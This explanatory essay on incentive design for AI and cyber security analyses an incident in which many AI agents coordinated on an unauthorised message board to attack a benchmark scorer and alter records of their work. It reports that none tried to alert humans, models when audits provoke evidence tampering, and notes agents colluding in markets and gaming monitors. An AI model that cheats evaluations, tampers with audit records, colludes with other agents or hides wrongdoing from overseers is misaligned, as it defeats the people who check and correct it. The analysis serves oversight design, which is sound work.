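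The agents cooperated more than self-interested participants would. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, and some agents gave the others information by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, though many of these volunteers thought their scores were already lost. Training may also have made the agents more cooperative. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If those runs scored well, training would have reinforced that kind of cooperation, but the published evidence can't confirm that it did.

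Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. If 1,200 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a crime, the chance that nobody reported it would be less than one in 100,000. Copies of the same model don't provide this protection, because they share inclinations. Rewards for whistleblowers work partly because employees differ, and a single dissenter can be enough to bring wrongdoing to light.

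OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report, though the investigators took no payment. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so the findings are better evidence of how the agents reasoned than of what would have stopped them.

### An audit worth attacking

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models how AI agents decide whether to attack. A *mean field game* has so many similar participants that each responds to the overall pattern rather than to particular others. In this model, every agent already has a correct answer that it got by a shortcut. The agent passes if the scorer looks only at the answer, and fails if the scorer checks how the agent got it. An attack may let the agent alter the record of what it did, but the agent scores nothing if it is caught.

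Let π be the probability that an agent gives to there being a check. If there is one, the agent gains by altering the record. If there isn't, it would have passed anyway, so attacking only exposes it to the risk of being caught. An attack is therefore worthwhile only if

π × (ψ + εaM̄) > (1 − π) × η,

which is the same as

π > η ÷ (η + ψ + εaM̄).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
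| η | Rate at which an attacker expects to be caught | 1 |
| ψ | Rate at which a single attacker can fix its own record | 1 |
| a | Speed at which attackers together find a method that works for everyone | 4 |
| ε | Weight that an agent gives to the benefit to others, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| M̄ | Largest number of agents on the board at once, as a share of all who joined | 0.474 |

Only the last value comes from the incident, where the board held at most 572 of its 1,206 agents at any one time. The others are illustrative. With these numbers, no agent attacks unless it thinks a check is more than 34% likely. Changing one feature at a time gives:

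| Change | Belief in a check needed for an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| A discovery makes an agent's own record five times easier to fix | 14% |
| Agents care only about themselves | 50% |
| Attackers expect to be caught twice as fast | 51% |
| The record is ten times harder to alter, alone or together | 84% |
| Nobody can alter the record | 100% |

A credible audit can provoke an attack. The agents here have already broken a rule, so the more firmly they believe in the audit, the more they gain by tampering with the evidence. In the inspection game, by contrast, a developer that expects an inspection is less likely to break the rule in the first place.

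An evaluator could remove the motive by announcing that nobody will check how agents get their answers, but that would encourage cheating and make the results useless. Making OpenAI's scorer match the benchmark's published description, which included a check, would not have helped either, because the agents had read that description and already believed it. A real check would have left their motive unchanged, and a successful attack would then have achieved something.

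Making agents expect to be caught would help, for example by planting decoys that no legitimate task would touch. But the more likely an agent thinks an audit is, the more detection is needed to deter it. In the example, η must reach about 1.9 to deter an agent that thinks an audit is 50% likely, and 17.5 to deter one that thinks it is 90% likely. An agent that is almost sure of failing has little left to lose, like a judgment-proof company. Detection must also happen often enough for agents to expect it. OpenAI's monitoring raised its first alert on 19 July, about a week after activity on the board died down.

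Graber therefore recommends keeping the record where agents can't alter it. In the model, this prevents an attack by any agent that isn't completely certain that a check will happen, if attacking carries some risk. Graber admits that this is close to true by definition, because altering the record is the only thing an attack can achieve in the model. In the incident, most of the sampled agents were also looking for solutions or earlier attempts, and 44 of the 100 were exploring opportunistically. Some of those agents might still have had a reason to attack even if the record had been secure.

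### What the model leaves unexplained

For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking. The share then climbed to about 92% in roughly 13 hours. The simplest version of Graber's model, in which every agent has the same belief, can't reproduce this pattern.

A later version does much better by assuming that beliefs varied widely and that six public discoveries each doubled an attacker's ability to fix its own record. It drops the collective terms, so the threshold becomes η ÷ (η + ψ). If η is 1 and ψ starts at 0.1, only agents that think a check is more than 91% likely attack at first. After six doublings, ψ is 6.4 and the threshold is about 14%. The agents that think a check is very likely account for the early plateau, and the rest join as the threshold falls.

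This version matches five of the six features that Graber set out to explain, but it takes the discovery times from the record instead of predicting them. A handful of coordinating agents and those they assigned made the discoveries, and a model of interchangeable agents can't represent leaders. The share of agents on the board that were attacking also levels off at about 83% instead of 92%, and the model can't explain why some agents never joined or why a few stopped.

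The agents in the best-fitting version also don't influence one another, and each responds separately to the same news. Graber acknowledges that this version is hardly a game, though the theory did show which interactions could be left out.

The fit is weak evidence for the model because Graber built it after the event, revised it several times, and adjusted five parameters to match six features of a single incident. Nobody has measured the agents' beliefs. The model implies that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain of a check, and researchers with access to the transcripts could test this. A better test would be to predict what new agents do in a sealed environment when the experimenter varies how they expect to be scored and whether they can reach the record.

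### Sanctions while agents are running

Pierucci and colleagues propose governing groups of agents much as a regulator governs companies. Their *Institutional AI* publishes a list of rules, monitors what the agents do, and moves any agent that breaks a rule through a series of states, such as warned, fined and suspended. An agent can return to good standing by behaving well. The system subtracts a penalty from the payoff of a forbidden action, without retraining the agents or inspecting their internal workings. If the penalty is always larger than the gain, obeying is an agent's best choice whatever its other goals.

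They argue that AI agents need formal penalties more than people do. Conscience, emotion and reputation help human institutions work, and AI agents may lack reliable equivalents. The Hugging Face agents had something like them. One asked the others whether it could email an outside researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected on ethical grounds. But their scruples seldom prevented harm, and their loyalty to one another made the attack larger.

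In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a simulated market. Two AI agents acted as firms selling the same two products. Each chose how much to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they often divided the market so that each firm dominated one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions, using three commercial models alone and in pairs:

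| Condition | Average severity of market division (0 to 4) | Runs with severe division |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the instructions | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and average severity was higher with the ban than without it for GPT-5 Mini. Penalties reduced average severity for every model and pair.

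A fine deters a firm from dividing the market only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the firm's gain. The fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, rising with repeated violations. If dividing the market raised a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,300 a round, the chance of detection would have to be at least about 66% for the lowest fine to deter it, and about 23% for the highest.

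The agents read the rules but did not always obey them. The system took action against at least one agent in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in all. The experiment is therefore better evidence that repeated penalties can curb collusion than that the threat alone prevents it. A warning might be enough when the first violation does little damage, as in this market, but not when the first violation is an attack on another company.

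It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Agents under the system received a notice every round with their current status and advice on recovering it, while those under the ban received one fixed text. None of the three conditions gave agents the notices without the fines.

The monitor also watched for two of the signs that the researchers used to score severity, firm specialisation and market concentration. Agents could improve on both measures and still keep prices high by producing less of everything. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines accounted for some of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Feedback could help them do so. Graber cites an experiment in which research agents that were told about a failed attempt to cheat evaded the next review more often.

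The fines worked, to the extent that they did, because the agents were instructed to maximise profit. A fine would matter to an agent with a different goal only if it interfered with that goal. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were trying to pass, so the equivalent penalty would have been a lower score, which many of them already expected. The system would also have needed to keep its log out of the agents' reach, since they would otherwise have had another record worth attacking.

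Sanctions also work only on agents that will keep running long enough to be affected by them. Losing later profits or a place in the market means little to an agent whose run is about to end. On the message board, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin the agents' own tasks. To restrain such agents, an operator would have to block dangerous actions in advance, because any penalty would come too late.

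## Attackers, firms and developers who stay outside the rules

The AI agents in the simulated market couldn't avoid the fines by leaving. Companies can often leave, and attackers never join. Rules that depend on consent must make joining worthwhile, a requirement called the participation constraint. This is unusually hard when the rules are meant to make everyone safer, because those who stay out still get much of the benefit.

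### Why a firm may leave a scheme that helps it

Suppose three firms share a network. Each can spend 3 on a precaution, such as stronger login checks, that is worth 2 to each of the three. No firm would do this alone, because it would pay 3 for a benefit of 2. If all three do it, each pays 3 and gets a benefit of 6, for a net gain of 3.

If one firm leaves, the other two still continue, because each precaution is worth 4 to the pair and costs 3. The firm that left gains 4 and pays nothing. Moving money between the firms can't solve this, because each needs at least 4 to stay voluntarily, or 12 in all, and the scheme produces only 9. Someone must either supply the missing 3 from outside or compel the firms to join.

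Every firm is better off by 3 than it would be with no scheme, but that doesn't guarantee that all of them will join. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) applies a stricter test, in which each firm must prefer joining to being the only outsider while the others carry on. The paper uses the term *exit equilibrium* for the outcome after one firm leaves. Security schemes often fail this test because security is *non-excludable*, meaning that members can't protect themselves without also protecting outsiders connected to them.

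Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no system of taxes and subsidies can guarantee all of the following in every network:

- Firms invest the amounts that minimise their total costs.
- Every firm joins voluntarily.
- The scheme pays out no more than it collects.

The proof gives examples in which any set of taxes would fail. One is a network with a hub, such as a cloud provider, whose security protects both itself and its clients. Suppose the hub has nine clients, and every $1 million it spends on security cuts the expected losses of all ten companies by 63%. The group would do best if the hub spent $2.3 million more than it would choose to spend alone, which would save the group $6.7 million after that cost.

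The extra spending reduces the hub's own expected loss by only $900,000, from $1 million to $100,000, so the hub needs a payment of $1.4 million to stay in the scheme. Each client also saves $900,000, but very little of that depends on its own membership. If one client left, the hub and the other eight would still choose almost as much security, and the departing client's expected loss would rise from $100,000 to about $111,000. A client will therefore pay at most about $11,000 to be a member. All nine together would pay $100,000, which leaves the scheme $1.3 million short.

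The theorem assumes that firms know one another's costs and losses, decide once, and consider leaving one at a time. It rules out only a guarantee that covers every network, so a mechanism may still work in particular networks. Naghizadeh and Liu find some where one does, including networks in which firms depend more on others' security than on their own and can agree to protect one another.

### When one firm's exit would end the scheme

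Suppose each firm's precaution in the three-firm example is worth only 1.4 to each of the three firms. If all three take precautions, each is left with 1.2. If one leaves, the other two would each pay 3 for a precaution worth only 2.8 to the pair, so they stop. The firm that left then gets nothing, so all three prefer to stay.

So the less valuable precaution is easier to sustain without outside help. Naghizadeh and Liu found a similar pattern in one group of simulations, where the temptation to leave and the shortage of money were worst when cooperation would have saved the most. In the original example, the two remaining firms could threaten to stop if the third left, but carrying out the threat would cost each of them 1. They might still carry it out if they expected to deal with the third firm again. Naghizadeh and Liu expect that punishing leavers in this way could make voluntary schemes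 work, though they don't prove it.

In a Caltech thesis on public goods, Healy suggests giving the largest share of the burden to those most tempted to withhold their contribution. If a firm in that position withdraws, most of the benefit disappears. For security, this works only if the firm most tempted to leave can also do most of the work.

The size of the group can matter too. When attackers get in through the least protected firm, a firm that neglects its security also endangers itself. Under Naghizadeh and Liu's formula, a group can stay together without outside money only if it has at most nine firms at one level of dependence on the least protected firm, or at most 43 at a higher level.

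Some models assume that everyone takes part. Alpcan (2018), in *Incentive Games and Mechanisms for Risk Management*, designs subsidies that encourage the units of an organization to spend more on security, and assumes that all the units follow the rules. This is reasonable for the divisions of a company, because the head office can require them to comply. Alpcan suggests that the same framework could apply to countries in an international organization, where the assumption is much harder to defend.

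### Required precautions and relaxed defenders

A law that compels all three firms to take the precaution leaves each with 3 instead of nothing. Such a law may achieve less when security also takes continuing effort, because some defenders may relax once others are better protected.

*Proactive Defense Against Physical Denial of Service Attacks using Poisson Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) studies this problem in botnets, networks of hijacked devices. In 2016 the Mirai botnet used about 100,000 devices to overwhelm a company that Twitter and Reddit relied on to direct internet traffic. Mirai spread to new devices by trying factory-set passwords. In the paper's model, only secure devices can recognise a suspicious login and lock it out.

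Suppose locking out a legitimate user costs a device's owner 1, and letting in an attacker costs 4. Owners then gain by locking out suspicious logins only if more than one in five is malicious. Suppose also that an attacker gains 1 from each device that lets it continue and loses 3 from each that locks it out. The attacker gives up if more than a quarter of all devices lock it out. If secure devices recognise every attack, the model gives these results:

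| Secure devices | Share of secure devices that lock out suspicious logins | Malicious share of suspicious logins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | More than one in five |
| 50% | 50% | One in five |
| 100% | 25% | One in five |

Once a quarter of devices are secure, requiring more to be secure doesn't reduce attacks further. If every secure device locked out suspicious logins, attackers would give up, and the lockouts would mostly inconvenience legitimate users. Owners therefore lock out fewer suspicious logins, until attacking is just worthwhile again. The same reasoning applies to the inspection game.

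Pawlick and Zhu find that rewarding owners for *active defence*, such as reporting an attempt to the internet provider, can do better. If an owner gains 19 from a correct report and loses 1 from a mistaken one, reporting is worthwhile whenever more than one in 20 suspicious logins is malicious, so the malicious share settles at that level. With a reward of 99, it settles at one in 100. But if being reported does attackers little harm, they carry on however many owners report them. Large rewards could also tempt owners to stage attacks on their own devices.

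Owners probably relax less than the model predicts. Most people never change a device's lockout settings and don't know how many login attempts are malicious, so any relaxing would have to come from manufacturers. Lockouts may also deter attackers less than the model predicts, because in practice they do attackers almost no harm. If the attacker's penalty for each lockout were 0.05 instead of 3, more than 95% of devices would have to lock the attacker out before it gave up. A legal minimum might then achieve little until nearly every device met it.

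### What deters different attackers

Attackers don't have to accept any rules, not even the entry requirements of a bug bounty. A designer can influence them only by changing what they expect to get from an attack:

chance of success × gain − cost of attacking − chance of punishment × penalty.

Suppose an attack costs 1 and succeeds 30% of the time. A criminal who wants money would gain 10 from success and has a 5% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing 20, so the attack is worth 1 on average. A state-backed group would gain the same amount from success, but its government shields it from punishment, so the attack is worth 2. Someone who wants the harm for its own sake might value success at 100. With the same risk of punishment as the criminal, the attack is worth 28 to that person.

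The table shows how far a designer would have to change one factor, leaving the others alone, before attacking stopped being worthwhile:

| Attacker | Reduce chance of success to | Take back this share of the gain | Raise penalty to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants money | 20% | One third | 40 |
| State-backed | 10% | Two thirds | No penalty works |
| Wants the harm itself | 2% | Nothing to take back | 580 |

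Against ordinary criminals, a government can use whichever method is cheapest. Against a state-backed group, it can try to punish the state behind the group, but a state already under heavy sanctions has less to lose. If the group is spying instead of stealing, there may also be nothing to recover, because the state keeps whatever it has learned.

A penalty of 580 may be more than any court can impose, and someone prepared to die in the attack may not care about penalties at all. Reducing the chance of success is the only approach that works against all three. It helps even when it deters no one, since an attacker who succeeds 2% of the time does much less damage than one who succeeds 30% of the time.

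### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that the agency also blames for a $1.5 billion theft from Bybit, another exchange, in 2025, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026).

The threat of punishment does little to deter these hackers, because they work for the North Korean government, which is unlikely to hand them over. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US officials believe the government uses such thefts to evade international sanctions and pay for weapons. Further sanctions might even increase its need for stolen money. Greig (2026) cites estimates in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that North Korea was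 behind almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. The average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026.

The authorities went after the money instead. By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, or about 46% of the total, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). On 2 November security companies had already put the frozen amount at about $3 billion, so most of the success probably came in the first few days. The money then became harder to follow. The thieves or their helpers had moved it through about 12,000 digital wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds.

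Freezing stolen money depends on voluntary cooperation too. The FBI asked companies to block transactions from the thieves' addresses, but several platforms replied that they were decentralised and couldn't stop anyone from trading. Thieves need only a few such platforms to get around everyone else's restrictions.

Recovering 46% may not be enough to deter the next theft. Suppose an attempt to steal $185 million costs $5 million to prepare and succeeds one time in ten. The authorities would have to recover more than 73% of the money to make such attempts unprofitable. If better security cut the success rate to one in 20, recovering 46% would be just enough. The cost and success rates are guesses, but the example shows why security and recovery work better together than either does alone.

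The effect of a freeze also depends on who loses the money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor quickly passes what it steals to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers bear the risk of a freeze. If North Korea has already received a lump sum, freezing the money doesn't reduce what it gained from this theft. It could still reduce the gain from the next one, because a launderer who expects to lose 46 cents of every stolen dollar can't afford to pay more than 54 cents for it.

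Governments can also regulate the exchanges that attackers steal from. Binance promised to repay its customers in full, so it has a strong financial reason to prevent another theft. But it doesn't pay for the harm that North Korean weapons might do to other people. That harm is an externality, so governments have a reason to require more security than exchanges would choose for themselves.

### Developers who decline to sign

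AI developers are easier to find and punish than hackers, but they can still refuse to join a voluntary agreement. On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list, but the call remains open to new signatories.

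The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks". If so, it matters who hasn't signed. A signatory that slows down to add precautions also makes its rivals a little safer, and a rival that hasn't signed can carry on without slowing down. That rival is in the same position as the firm that leaves the three-firm scheme and gains 4.

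So far, outsiders gain little by not signing Macron's Paris Call, because it requires little of its signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems, but that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

An agreement can attract more signatures by requiring less. If the precaution in the three-firm example cost 1.5 instead of 3, each firm would take it without any agreement. All three would sign a promise to take it, but the promise would change nothing. In September, AI executives signed an accord to police themselves after a White House meeting. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". A long list of signatures on such a document is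 weak evidence that anyone will behave differently. For the same reason, a company's absence from the Paris Call doesn't show that it is careless.

### Models that never go on sale

A developer can also avoid rules that apply only when it releases a model. Suppose a model would earn its developer 10 on the market, or 6 if only the company's own staff used it, for instance to speed up research. A law requires precautions costing 5 before release:

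| Rule applies to | Release with precautions | Internal use | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models only | 5 | 6, without precautions | Internal use |
| All models | 5 | 1, with precautions | Release |

The narrower rule keeps the unsafe model off the market, but the developer goes on using it without the precautions. A licensing test has the same gap, because developers who don't apply may still run their unsafe models themselves.

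Internal models can harm outsiders, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Holding back a dangerous model may be responsible, and a regulator shouldn't discourage it. But outsiders learn less about models that stay inside a company. Under its pilot with OpenAI, for example, Transluce can't publish its results on such models. To enforce a rule that covered internal use, inspectors would need access to the company, since outsiders would have no product to test.

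### Making it costly to stay out

Governments can require developers to take part, but a developer may move abroad, as the risky one did in the two-contract example when leaving was cheaper than the fee of 3. Moving would not exempt a developer if the rule applied to every company selling in the country, wherever it was based. A developer would then pay the fee if its sales there were worth 20, but give up the market if they were worth only 1.

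A large economy can therefore set such conditions alone, but a small one may need partners. The partners would face the same problem as the three firms, because each would benefit if the others enforced strict rules while it attracted the developers who wanted to avoid those rules.

Conditions on market access can also keep firms in a scheme without a subsidy. A firm gains only 1 by leaving the three-firm scheme. If only members could bid for public contracts, and this right were worth more than 1 to each firm, all three would stay. Naghizadeh and Liu's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only schemes that rely on taxes and payments among participants. Judging by their results, the most useful schemes will need the largest extra incentives of this kind.

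Conditions for selling a model don't affect a developer that never sells it, but that developer still needs computing power. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies make them. A government could ban chip makers and data centres from supplying developers that don't accept inspections. The ban would apply before a model existed, whatever the developer planned to do with it.

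The condition works only if other sources of computing power are expensive enough. If accepting inspections and fixing what they found cost a developer 5, and buying chips through an unregulated supplier added only 2, the developer would use that supplier. Developers may also own enough chips already. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so limits on supply would do little to stop someone who had stolen a model or downloaded a publicly released one.

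### Defences that need no consent from the attacker

Potential victims can protect themselves without the cooperation of attackers, foreign governments or developers. They can fix known flaws, keep backups and limit how much damage one stolen password can do. These measures reduce the chance of success for every kind of attacker, including those whom no penalty would deter. Other preparations limit the harm after a successful attack. For example, Binance had enough in reserve to cover 90% of the missing assets, which protected its customers but did not deter the thieves.

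This is the most dependable response to attackers, but defenders can prepare only for attacks they can imagine. Imagining them is harder when the attacker may be an AI model that nobody outside its developer has examined. Better protection at one company may also lead the attacker to target another.

Defenders also have to cooperate with one another, and they may be as reluctant as the three firms in the first example. Unlike attackers, they will usually accept help. In the network with nine clients, the hub needs $1.3 million more than the clients would pay voluntarily. A government could pay the difference and get good value, because the hub's extra security would save the group $6.7 million. It might also subsidize shared software such as curl, which protects many companies that contribute nothing to its upkeep.
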